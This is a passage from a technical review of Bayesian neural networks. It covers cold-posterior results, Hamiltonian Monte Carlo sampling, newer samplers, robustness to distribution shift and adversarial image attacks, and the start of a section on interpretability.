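This distribution is the ordinary posterior at T = 1. At T = 0.1 it is much narrower, as if every training example had occurred ten times, and as T approaches zero it concentrates on the points of highest posterior density. It raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood, unlike the tempered posterior of SafeBayes. With a Gaussian prior, this difference is equivalent to a change in the prior's width.

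At T = 1, the ordinary posterior, averaging predictions gave worse accuracy and log scores than a single network trained by SGD. For the image classifier, lowering the temperature below 0.1 greatly improved both measures. Even at T = 0.0001, the averaged predictions did better than those from the ordinary posterior and the SGD network, which had an accuracy of 92.2%. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

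Wenzel and colleagues then found the same practice in eight earlier papers, often with little comment. In one, the cooling came from a programming mistake, and in another it was inadvertent. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

If the prior and likelihood were right, no other temperature could do better on average than the standard posterior's temperature of 1, so the better results at another temperature mean that either the sampling was inaccurate or the prior or likelihood was wrong. SafeBayes corrected misspecification in the opposite direction, by making the posterior wider. A reply on Gelman's statistics blog, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), raised the question of how good the posterior could be when it is "inaccurate or bogus".

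Wenzel and colleagues had anticipated the question about sampling. They built small networks and drew artificial data from the networks' own prior, so that T = 1 had to be best. Their sampler did perform best at T = 1, and it agreed closely with a more exact method. Changing the batch size in the real experiments did not remove the effect.

The prior seemed a more likely cause. Before training, a typical ResNet-20 drawn from it put most of the CIFAR-10 images into the same few classes, which is implausible for a varied collection of photographs. But changing the prior's variance didn't fix the problem. In separate experiments with simpler networks, deeper and wider ones needed colder posteriors.

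One of their experiments tests the claim that averaging helps most when data are scarce. They shrank the training sets and compared the ordinary posterior with a point estimate under the same prior. On images, the posterior's log score worsened only mildly, while the point estimate's worsened a lot. On film reviews, the posterior's score worsened more than the point estimate's. Scarce data can therefore make a poor prior more harmful, even though it also makes averaging more valuable.

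### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues tried to sample the posterior as accurately as possible, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Neal had called hybrid Monte Carlo. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground has higher posterior probability. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point with a test that corrects for errors in the simulation. Unlike the 2020 sampler, their version uses the whole training set at every step.

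The networks were again a ResNet-20 and the film-review classifier. The ResNet used a different normalization layer, because the usual one makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Izmailov and colleagues also left out data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of each image. They used 40,960 of CIFAR-10's training images, which divide evenly among 512 of Google's TPU chips.

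Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 small steps, or roughly an hour. The team ran three independent chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for a single SGD network.

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One SGD network | 83.44% |
| Variational inference | 86.45% |
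| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49% |
| Batch-based MCMC with a cyclical step size | 89.63% |
| HMC | 89.64% |

HMC also had the best log scores on CIFAR-10, the harder CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. On five small regression problems, it generally matched or beat the other methods. For the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score. The choice of prior made little difference. HMC beat SGD on CIFAR-10 with prior variances from 1/40 to 1, and three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the reviews.

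The individual HMC samples were worse than SGD networks, and many were overconfident, giving the correct label of a test image a probability near 1 or near 0. Averaging them still produced accurate and reasonably calibrated predictions, so on the original test images, the benefit of combining samples that disagreed outweighed the loss from using worse samples. On corrupted images, the benefit no longer outweighed the loss, and HMC lost its advantage.

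The comparison with SGD favors the posterior in one respect, because the SGD network scored only 83.4% for lack of augmentation and with fewer images. The SGD network of Wenzel and colleagues, trained with augmentation on all 50,000 images, scored 92.2% after 200 passes. The two networks differ in other details, but a practitioner who wanted accuracy would clearly have preferred the second network to 720 HMC samples. The study does support a gain from averaging when the model and data are held fixed.

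The table also gives little reason to think the gain depends on exact sampling. The cyclical method, which uses small batches and omits the correction step, matched HMC's accuracy. Its predicted labels agreed with HMC's on 92.7% of test images, close to the 94.0% on which a single HMC chain agreed with the other two.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher, has doubted that the HMC chains covered the posterior at all, and the study's own checks are inconclusive. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain, using a ratio that should be close to 1 if all the chains sample the same distribution. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but it was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different parts of the weight space.

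Some of that difference is harmless, because swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Chains can therefore sample different weights and still represent the same functions, so agreement between their predictions is a more relevant check than agreement between their weights.

That check can still miss a region that holds more of the probability, because three chains that start in similar ways may all find the same kind of region. Izmailov and colleagues concede that most of the posterior could in principle lie in regions the method never finds. In a space with so many dimensions, a huge region of mediocre settings can hold more probability than a small region of excellent ones.

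If Bushnaq is right, 89.64% is the accuracy of a good ensemble that HMC found, and nobody knows the accuracy of the exact posterior. These samples still predicted better than one network, but that would no longer be evidence that Bayes' rule gives the right weights for averaging predictions.

### Why cooling helped

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the disagreement with the 2020 results to data augmentation. Using the code of Wenzel and colleagues, they switched it on and off, with either type of normalization layer, and measured the accuracy on CIFAR-10:

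| Training set-up | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, usual normalization | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Augmentation, replacement normalization | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| No augmentation, usual normalization | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| No augmentation, replacement normalization | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling helped when they used augmentation and hurt when they didn't, whichever layer they used. A plausible reason is that the shifted and flipped copies add information, but the likelihood still counts each image only once. The posterior is then too wide given the information in the data, and a lower temperature narrows it. If so, the ordinary posterior was based on a misspecified model. Still, a cold posterior had the best accuracy in the table, so anyone using this sampler for its accuracy would keep both the augmentation and the cooling.

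Augmentation can't explain the poor result on film reviews, since text needs no flipping or shifting. Izmailov and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Using the original code with its default settings, they got an accuracy of 85.5% at T = 1, where Wenzel and colleagues had reported 81%. Small-batch samplers are sensitive to such settings. Noise from the batches can spread the samples too widely, and cooling may partly compensate for this.

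Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blames the likelihood for a different reason. The makers of CIFAR-10 told their labellers that it was worse to include a doubtful image than to leave out a good one. Suppose that S people label every image and it enters the data set only if they all agree. If each of them independently chooses label y with probability p(y | x, θ), the probability that all of them choose it is

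p(y | x, θ)^S

If three labellers each independently choose a label with probability 0.8, all three choose it with probability 0.51. A label that all S labellers agreed on carries about as much evidence as S ordinary labels, but the usual likelihood counts it as one. Raising the likelihood to a power above 1 corrects this only approximately, because a full calculation would also need the images that the labellers rejected.

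Aitchison tested the idea on a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 50 people had labelled each of the 10,000 test images. He trained on those images and tested on the usual training set. Cooling helped a great deal with one label per image, but hardly at all with all the labels. He accepts that this is unsurprising, since 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as cooling does, but he argues that a Bayesian should use all the available labels and then has little need to cool.

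A second experiment replaced some of the labels with random ones. As the noise increased, cooling stopped helping and eventually made predictions worse. We would expect this if cooling helps because the labels are unusually clean. It is hard to explain by a bad prior, because adding label noise would not improve the prior.

The most direct test used photographs of galaxies, because the original collection had not been selected for agreement between its volunteer labellers. Cooling helped somewhat on 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, but much more on the 12,500 with the highest agreement. Aitchison trained on rotated copies of the photographs, and this augmentation may account for part of the improvement on the random sample.

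Selection of labels can't fully explain the benefit of cooling on CIFAR-10, since the same carefully chosen labels showed no benefit once Izmailov and colleagues turned off augmentation. Aitchison himself expects several causes, including inaccurate sampling and other kinds of misspecification. In both main explanations, though, the model describes the data wrongly, because its likelihood understates how much information each image carries.

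Cooling also helps models that don't average over a posterior. Aitchison removed the normalization layers from a network and trained a point estimate with a conventional prior, and it did far better at low temperatures. Engineers make a similar adjustment when they tune the penalty on large weights by trial and error. Bayesians do much the same when they tune the temperature T on held-out data, and the justification for both practices is that they work.

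### Sampling since 2024

Newer methods get samples with a small fraction of HMC's computation by starting from trained networks. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, process the batches in one order and then in reverse, which cancels much of the error from using batches. An extra penalty on distance keeps their sampler near a trained solution, so it doesn't explore the whole posterior, but they can run it from several solutions and combine the results.

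Paulin and colleagues tested small networks on classifying pictures of clothing, hair colour in celebrity photographs, and pneumonia in chest X-rays. The sampled versions had slightly better accuracy and much better calibration than ensembles of the same size. Samplers that tried to explore the whole posterior in the same number of passes did less well on the clothing pictures, the only data used for that comparison.

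The CIFAR-10 experiment used a network with 73 million parameters, without data augmentation or cooling. Ordinary training reached 87.3% accuracy. Averaging the weights from the last stage of training into a single network, a non-Bayesian technique that takes little extra compute, raised this to 89.4%. Sampling around that network gave 89.8%, but this further gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

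The probabilities improved far more. The average log score rose from −0.56 to −0.31, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class rose from 0.57 to 0.73. A measure of calibration error fell from 0.014 to 0.005. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so it reflects almost none of these improvements.

Paulin and colleagues point out that their sampler's 89.8% accuracy after 90 passes through the data exceeds the 89.6% that HMC reached after 60 million. Their network was different and much larger, and they had 50,000 training images instead of 40,960, so the comparison is weak evidence of which sampler is better. It does show how much changing the network, instead of the inference, can improve accuracy.

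Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, use a sampler that moves at a constant speed and relies on the randomness of the mini-batches to change direction. Without corrections, the samples are biased because the noise is stronger in some directions than others, and in larger networks the sampler can move into regions of very poor fit. Sommer and colleagues therefore rescale the noise, adjust the step size during sampling and reject steps with unusually large numerical errors.

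On three small regression problems, the rescaled version matched or nearly matched a full-data sampler that made the same number of passes. Larger networks also needed the other safeguards. The table gives results for an 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a 22-million-parameter transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. Log scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log score | Imagenette accuracy | Imagenette log score |
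|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 | 76.88% | −0.986 |
| Older cyclical sampler | 91.40% | −0.258 | 76.38% | −0.782 |
| Older sampler with momentum | 91.04% | −0.291 | 75.78% | −0.784 |
| Sommer and colleagues | 91.35% | −0.260 | 77.32% | −0.771 |

On CIFAR-10 the new sampler made about 14% fewer errors than the ensemble, though the older cyclical sampler did very slightly better. On Imagenette the new sampler was less than half a percentage point more accurate than the ensemble and the older samplers were less accurate, but all three samplers had clearly better log scores than the ensemble. Sommer and colleagues also sampled a small language model with 10.8 million parameters, and the new sampler improved its text predictions at every initial step size they tried. The older momentum sampler made the predictions much worse when the step size was badly chosen.

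These gains are over an ensemble, which is a stronger baseline than a single network, and they come at T = 1 or close to it. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that their samples retain some bias, because they estimate the noise separately for each weight and ignore correlations in the noise between weights. Nobody has checked the samples from these larger networks against an exact posterior, and there is no practical way to. Sampling also starts where ordinary training ends, so it uses extra compute that the ensemble did not get, and part of the advantage might disappear if the ensemble had the same amount.

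## Are Bayesian predictions more robust to changed or manipulated inputs?

When inputs change, the averaged predictions of several separately trained networks are usually more robust than those of a single network. Sampling the posterior more accurately has worked less well, and on noisy or blurred images the sampled networks can lose far more accuracy than an ordinary one. In the most careful tests, Bayesian networks have failed about as badly as ordinary networks on deliberately manipulated inputs.

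Bayesian predictions may be more robust because they average over parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well. Far from the data, these settings may predict different classes, so the averaged prediction should be less confident than a single setting's usually is.

### Confidence far from the data

Ordinary networks become overconfident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for the most widely used type, ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, so an input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually enters a piece it never leaves. From there on, each class's logit, the raw score that the network converts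 into a probability, changes at a constant rate. For almost every direction, and under a mild condition on the network, the gap between the highest logit and the rest then grows without limit, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

With two classes, a logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If the logit grows in proportion to distance, it is 4 at twice the distance, which gives 0.98, and 10 at five times the distance, which gives 0.99995. Temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate a trained network, divides every logit by the same constant, so confidence still approaches 1, but at a greater distance. (This temperature is unrelated to that of a cold posterior.) Images have bounded pixel values, so no image can be infinitely far from the others and the theorem doesn't directly apply, but Hein and colleagues still found noise images that their networks classified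 with high confidence.

A distribution over the weights limits this growth. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks whose weights have a Gaussian distribution. If the logit has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is approximately

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. Far from the data, the mean grows with distance and the variance with its square. The square root in the denominator therefore grows as fast as the numerator, and the ratio levels off. Suppose that at distance d the mean is 2d and the variance is d². The point estimate's confidence still approaches 1, but the averaged confidence approaches 0.96. If the standard deviation is four times as large, the limit is 0.69.

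Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough to keep the limit below 1. It also leaves the predicted labels unchanged, because a mean logit of zero still gives a probability of one half.

A limit below 1 can still be too high. In the example, the averaged confidence rises from 0.84 at d = 1 to 0.96 far away, where the model has no relevant data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this overconfidence to the variance, which grows too slowly. They add infinitely many extra ReLU features whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The averaged probabilities then become equal across classes far from the data, while predictions near the data hardly change.

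The experiments in the original paper were encouraging but uneven. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average confidence of 98.9% on images of random noise scaled up a hundredfold. The last-layer method lowered this to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. On the ten classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same method left confidence on scaled-up noise at 99.9%, while a Gaussian over all the layers lowered it to 55.6%. In a more realistic test, a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has no class for house numbers, was tested on photographs of them. Average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%.

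These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior's width with a criterion that favored low confidence on noise images. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4% in the two-class CIFAR-10 experiment, although the predicted labels did not change.

Non-Bayesian methods can also reduce overconfidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an output class whose probability comes to dominate far from the data, and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes.

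### A pixel that is always zero

All of these results concern confidence, not accuracy under changed conditions. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study's averaged predictions lost their advantage on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, they were right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same.

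Their simplest case uses MNIST. The digits sit in the middle of a black square, so a pixel in the corner is zero in every training image. Consider the weight that connects this pixel to a unit in the first layer:

1. During training the network always multiplies the weight by zero, so its value has no effect on the likelihood.
2. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is therefore identical to its prior. Each posterior sample contains a fresh random draw.
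3. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights has nothing to gain from a nonzero value, so it shrinks the weight to zero.
4. At test time, noise gives the pixel a nonzero value. The ordinary network multiplies that value by zero, and the Bayesian network multiplies it by random numbers.

Take a single logistic unit for which the rest of the image gives a logit of 2. Let the corner weight have a standard deviation of 1 and the pixel a value of 3. The ordinary unit's confidence stays at 0.88. For the Bayesian one, the logit now has a variance of 9, and the earlier formula gives

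σ( 2 / √(1 + 9π/8) ) = σ(0.94) ≈ 0.72

A hundred border pixels with values of 0.3 have the same effect as a single one with a value of 3, because the variances of independent contributions add up. MNIST pixels usually run from 0 to 1, so the effect doesn't require extreme pixel values.

So far this looks sensible. A corner pixel has lit up for the first time, and because the model has no data on what that means, its prediction becomes less confident. The predicted label doesn't change, because the random weight raises the logit as often as it lowers it.

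Hidden layers break this symmetry. A ReLU unit passes on positive disturbances and blocks negative ones, so random disturbances no longer cancel. Suppose there are four hidden units whose inputs would otherwise sum to exactly zero, each has its own random weight on the corner pixel, and the logit falls by the total of their outputs. With the pixel at 3, each one's output averages 3/√(2π), or about 1.2. The logit falls by 4.8 on average, from 2 to −2.8, and the averaged probability of the correct class drops to about a quarter. The prediction is now wrong, and more posterior samples won't correct it. In a real network, some units would raise the logit and others would lower it, but nothing in training makes these effects balance for inputs of this kind.

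Pixels that never light up are easy to spot and remove, but the same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a fixed linear relation. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for example, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Noise that makes the pixels unequal then affects the prediction through that difference. Convolutional networks slide the same small filter over the whole image, so they have no separate weight for a corner pixel, but Izmailov and colleagues prove a similar result for the patches that the filter covers.

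They checked the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images in selected directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, noise badly hurt the Bayesian network and hardly affected the point estimate. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. If the explanation is right, noise should also do more harm than shifting or rotating an image, because noise breaks linear relations between pixels while shifts and rotations mostly preserve them. The sampled networks were in fact most robust to shifts, rotations and similar changes.

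The main experiments used small networks and compared a chain of 90 posterior samples with a single network and with an ensemble of ten. On MNIST images with added fog or brightness, one version of the sampled convolutional network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the sampled convolutional network scored almost 20 points below both the single network and the ensemble. On STL-10, a different collection of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, it did better than the single network but worse than the ensemble.

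Ordinary training has an advantage here because it penalizes large weights. Without this penalty, the weight on a dead pixel stays at its random starting value, and a point estimate is vulnerable too. Deep ensembles are also protected, since every member is a regularized solution, and so are several approximations built around such solutions. A method can therefore be more robust because it is further from the exact posterior, which is hard to reconcile with the view that approximation error is the main obstacle to Bayesian deep learning.

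This effect is another reason a poor prior can do more harm when data are scarce. A small training set has more directions in which the inputs happen not to vary, so more of the posterior is the same as the prior. Izmailov and colleagues found that sampled networks could do worse than a point estimate when the training set was very small.

### Changing the prior

The prior causes this problem, not Bayes' rule or the sampler. An independent Gaussian prior on the weights assumes that an unlit corner pixel is as likely to matter as a pixel in the middle of the digit, and the training data can't correct that assumption.

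Izmailov and colleagues propose a different prior for the first layer:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior allows large weights in directions where the inputs vary a lot, but its variance is only ε in directions where they never vary. With ε = 0.01, the corner weight in the logistic example has a standard deviation of 0.1, and a pixel value of 3 leaves the confidence at 0.88. Building the prior requires the training inputs but not their labels.

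With this prior, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 became much more robust, and competitive with deep ensembles. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior alone made little difference, and the researchers had to add a second prior that constrains the sum of the weights. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast, the Bayesian average still did worse than the point estimate.

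The repair makes the network insensitive to directions in which the training inputs never varied, so an unfamiliar signal there no longer causes errors, but it no longer lowers the confidence either. That is right for camera noise in the corner of a picture, but it would be wrong for a tumour near the edge of a scan, where no training image had anything. The same random weights produce both the disagreement that is supposed to warn users about unfamiliar inputs and the disturbance that ruins accuracy, and the training data can't show whether the network should ignore a new signal or become less confident.

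### Comparisons under natural shifts

Most evidence on robustness comes from methods that need much less computation than HMC. The usual starting point is a 2019 comparison in which Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted data. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Ovadia's comparison, accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates both deteriorated as the shift grew, and deep ensembles were generally among the most robust methods. In 2023 Seligmann and colleagues tested more realistic shifts and found that methods combining several separately trained solutions often improved accuracy and calibration, by amounts that depended on the task and the network.

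Artificial corruptions usually change one thing at a time, whereas data from a new laboratory may differ in equipment, animals and labelling habits all at once. Sørensen and colleagues therefore studied rodent sleep recordings, in which each four-second window must be labelled as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained two kinds of network on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice, then tested them on 36 more such recordings and on recordings from five unfamiliar groups: mice with narcolepsy, three groups of mice from other laboratories (one group also differed genetically), and rats.

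The study compared a point estimate with nine approximate methods. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three stages and multiplied by 100. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections. MultiSWAG trains ten networks, fits a Gaussian around each and averages over all of them. The Langevin sampler adds noise to ordinary training steps to explore the region around one trained solution.

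| Method | U-Sleep, familiar mice | U-Sleep, shifted groups | CNN-GRU, familiar mice | CNN-GRU, shifted groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| Langevin sampler | 91.7 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 91.7 | 82.1 | 91.3 | 79.7 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 91.9 | 78.9 |

Every method lost accuracy on the shifted groups, but averaging improved accuracy more there than on familiar mice. With U-Sleep, the ensemble also raised the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct sleep stage from 0.62 to 0.74 on the shifted groups. Temperature scaling barely raised it, so the ensemble did more than lower confidence uniformly.

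This is good evidence for averaging several separately trained networks, but weaker evidence for more specifically Bayesian methods. MultiSWAG was the most reliable method across both networks by log score, which suggests some benefit from the Gaussian around each solution, but the plain ensemble had the best average log score on the shifted groups with either network. The ensembles also used ten trained networks, while the point estimate used one. An older non-Bayesian system designed for rodent sleep scored 79.6 on the shifted groups, close to the best results for CNN-GRU, though its probabilities were much worse.

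The last-layer Laplace approximation matched the point estimate to every reported digit. This doesn't contradict the theorem about last-layer Gaussians, which concerns the limit of infinite distance from the training data, because the rat data are only a finite distance from the mouse data. Sørensen and colleagues also chose the prior's width by accuracy on familiar mice, without the noise images that Kristiadi and colleagues used to tune theirs.

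### Intervals that stop containing the truth

Predicting a quantity is a harder test of uncertainty than choosing among three labels, because the true value can fall outside the range seen in training. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested twelve methods on seven engineering data sets. Under mild shift, the test data leaned towards one end of a physical variable, and under severe shift they usually lay wholly outside the training range. In the severe cases, for instance, the models had to predict the strength of concrete more than 28 days old from tests on younger concrete, or the output of a power plant in the hottest quarter of hours from data on cooler hours.

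Each method gave 95% intervals. The table shows how often these intervals contained the true value, averaged over the seven data sets. It also shows their average width under the severe shift, as a share of the target's full range.

| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Width, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network trained to predict quantiles | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
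| Variational Bayesian network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The Bayesian methods and the ensemble beat the single network in every column, as the argument from disagreement predicts. But under a severe shift, the variational network's 95% intervals missed the true value almost half the time. The eleven methods that always give an interval showed no systematic difference on a score that penalizes both misses and needless width, though seven data sets provide little power to detect one.

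The ensemble's intervals failed because they did not widen enough, although they tended to be wider where the errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65). ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines, and members trained on the same data may continue a trend in similar directions, in which case their disagreement understates their errors.

The width of a Gaussian process's intervals far from the data depends on the kernel, the part of the prior that specifies how smooth the function is. On data from a ship's propulsion system, the default kernel produced intervals that contained every true value but were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Choosing kernels by validation reduced coverage to 0.80. On the heating needs of buildings, the same procedure raised coverage from 0.08 to 0.48. Across all the methods Lawal and colleagues tuned, improvements on validation data were almost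 uncorrelated with improvements under severe shift (correlation 0.04). Validation on familiar data can't show how wide an interval should be elsewhere, so good Bayesian intervals there require a prior based on knowledge of the problem.

Sampling the posterior with HMC doesn't guarantee wide intervals either. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) opens with a table that rates classical networks "poor" on robustness to unfamiliar data and Bayesian ones "improved". The paper's experiment is much less favourable to Bayesian networks. Sheinkman and Wade generated 500 noisy points from the curve x² sin(10x), trained on the 370 in the middle of the range and tested on the 130 at the two ends. They used networks with one hidden layer of 20 to 2,000 units, fitted with HMC and with variational inference.

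Outside the training range, HMC with ReLU units had lower average error than any variational network, but its intervals almost never contained the true values. In networks with 200 ReLU units, neither HMC nor variational inference produced the expected rise in uncertainty. As the networks became wider, variational inference with ReLU units gave the best balance, although it makes far stronger simplifying assumptions about the posterior than HMC does.

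Sheinkman and Wade call the test extreme and didn't expect any model to pass it. The result shows that Bayesian uncertainty may not widen as expected outside the training range, even for a one-dimensional curve. They didn't test an ordinary network, so the result doesn't show that Bayesian networks are worse than classical ones. HMC's intervals were already too narrow inside the training range, and the researchers suggest that the chains may not have moved freely between regions of the posterior. If the chains stayed in one region, their samples would resemble one another and extrapolate alike, and the narrow intervals would be a fault of the sampling. The exact posterior might give better intervals, but a user would have only the samples.

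### Deliberately manipulated inputs

To fool an image classifier, an attacker looks for a change that is too small for a person to notice but makes the classifier give the wrong label. An attacker with access to the network can use its gradient to find which way to change each pixel to raise the loss. A simple attack changes the pixels in one step, and a stronger one takes many small steps while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to the stronger attack.

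*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect that averaging over a posterior makes predictions more robust to such attacks. Real images occupy a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values. Training determines how a network behaves along that slice, but not how steeply its output changes when an image leaves it, and attacks exploit that steepness. Networks drawn from the posterior are steep in different directions. With unlimited data and a sufficiently large network, their gradients average to zero, so the averaged gradient gives an attacker no direction in which to change the image.

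The dead pixel example illustrates this argument. In the logistic model, the corner pixel's weight is positive as often as negative, so at a pixel value of zero the averaged prediction has no slope with respect to that pixel. Raising the pixel to 3 still cut the confidence from 0.88 to 0.72. A vanishing gradient at the original image protects against very small changes and against attackers who depend on that gradient, but it doesn't make larger changes harmless.

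Carbone and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), made the same case. Networks sampled with HMC reportedly kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under the many-step attack.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind these experiments and found that the attacks had not worked properly. The code converted scores into probabilities twice. It also averaged the individual networks' gradients instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which made many gradients exactly zero. An attack with a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged, so the network appears robust. After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, the HMC network's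 accuracy under attack was 2.2%. For variational inference, it fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%.

They then ran their own tests with four inference methods, including HMC for the smaller networks. The attacker could sample from the posterior and used ten samples at each step. The table shows accuracy before and after the many-step attack. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Data and network | Method | Original images | Altered images |
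|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Ordinary training | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | Ordinary training | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | HMC | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary training | 93.5% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Variational inference | 94.8% | 5.3% |

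None of these differences is large enough to matter. Smaller alterations didn't reveal a Bayesian advantage either.

A model that misclassifies an altered image could still be useful if its uncertainty about that image were high. Feng and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of original and altered images, rejecting the most uncertain predictions first and averaging the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5 and random rejection 50. Against an attack designed to lower the uncertainty as well as change the label, three of the methods scored between 17 and 28 on MNIST, because they rejected mostly original images. HMC scored 60, so its uncertainty still carried some information, but it scored only 41 on Fashion-MNIST.

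Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that the theorem describes networks of realistic size trained on finite data, but not the theorem itself. In a table published a year later, Sheinkman and Wade still describe Bayesian networks as less sensitive to adversarial attacks. According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training is the only defence that has withstood almost a decade of attempts to break it at the usual attack strengths. In this method, the network learns from altered images as well as original ones. It works for point estimates, and some researchers have combined it with Bayesian training.

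## Does a posterior make a model easier to interpret?

A posterior helps people interpret a model whose parameters already mean something, such as a regression or a short list of rules. The weights of a neural network have no such meaning, and a distribution over them doesn't give them any. A network's posterior can still show which inputs matter and how much an explanation would change under other weights that also fit the data. Researchers also use posterior samples to study networks trained in the ordinary way.

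Arbel and colleagues present Bayesian neural networks as a response to several weaknesses of ordinary neural networks, including their lack of interpretability. As an example, they describe doctors who hesitate to rely on a diagnosis they can't explain. But a posterior primarily supplies probabilities rather than the reasons those doctors want. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton distinguished transparency from explanations produced after the fact. A model can be transparent because a person could work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, or because each input and parameter has its own meaning. An after-the-fact explanation, such as a picture of the pixels that influenced a decision, can be useful without revealing how the model works.

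### Parameters that people can read

Suppose a linear model predicts house prices, and the posterior for the value of an extra square metre has a mean of €3,000 and a standard deviation of €200. Anyone can understand that statement and dispute it. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) uses Bayesian linear regression to show how such uncertainty carries over to the explanation of a single prediction. The contribution of feature i, relative to a baseline, is

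w_i (x_i − x̃_i)

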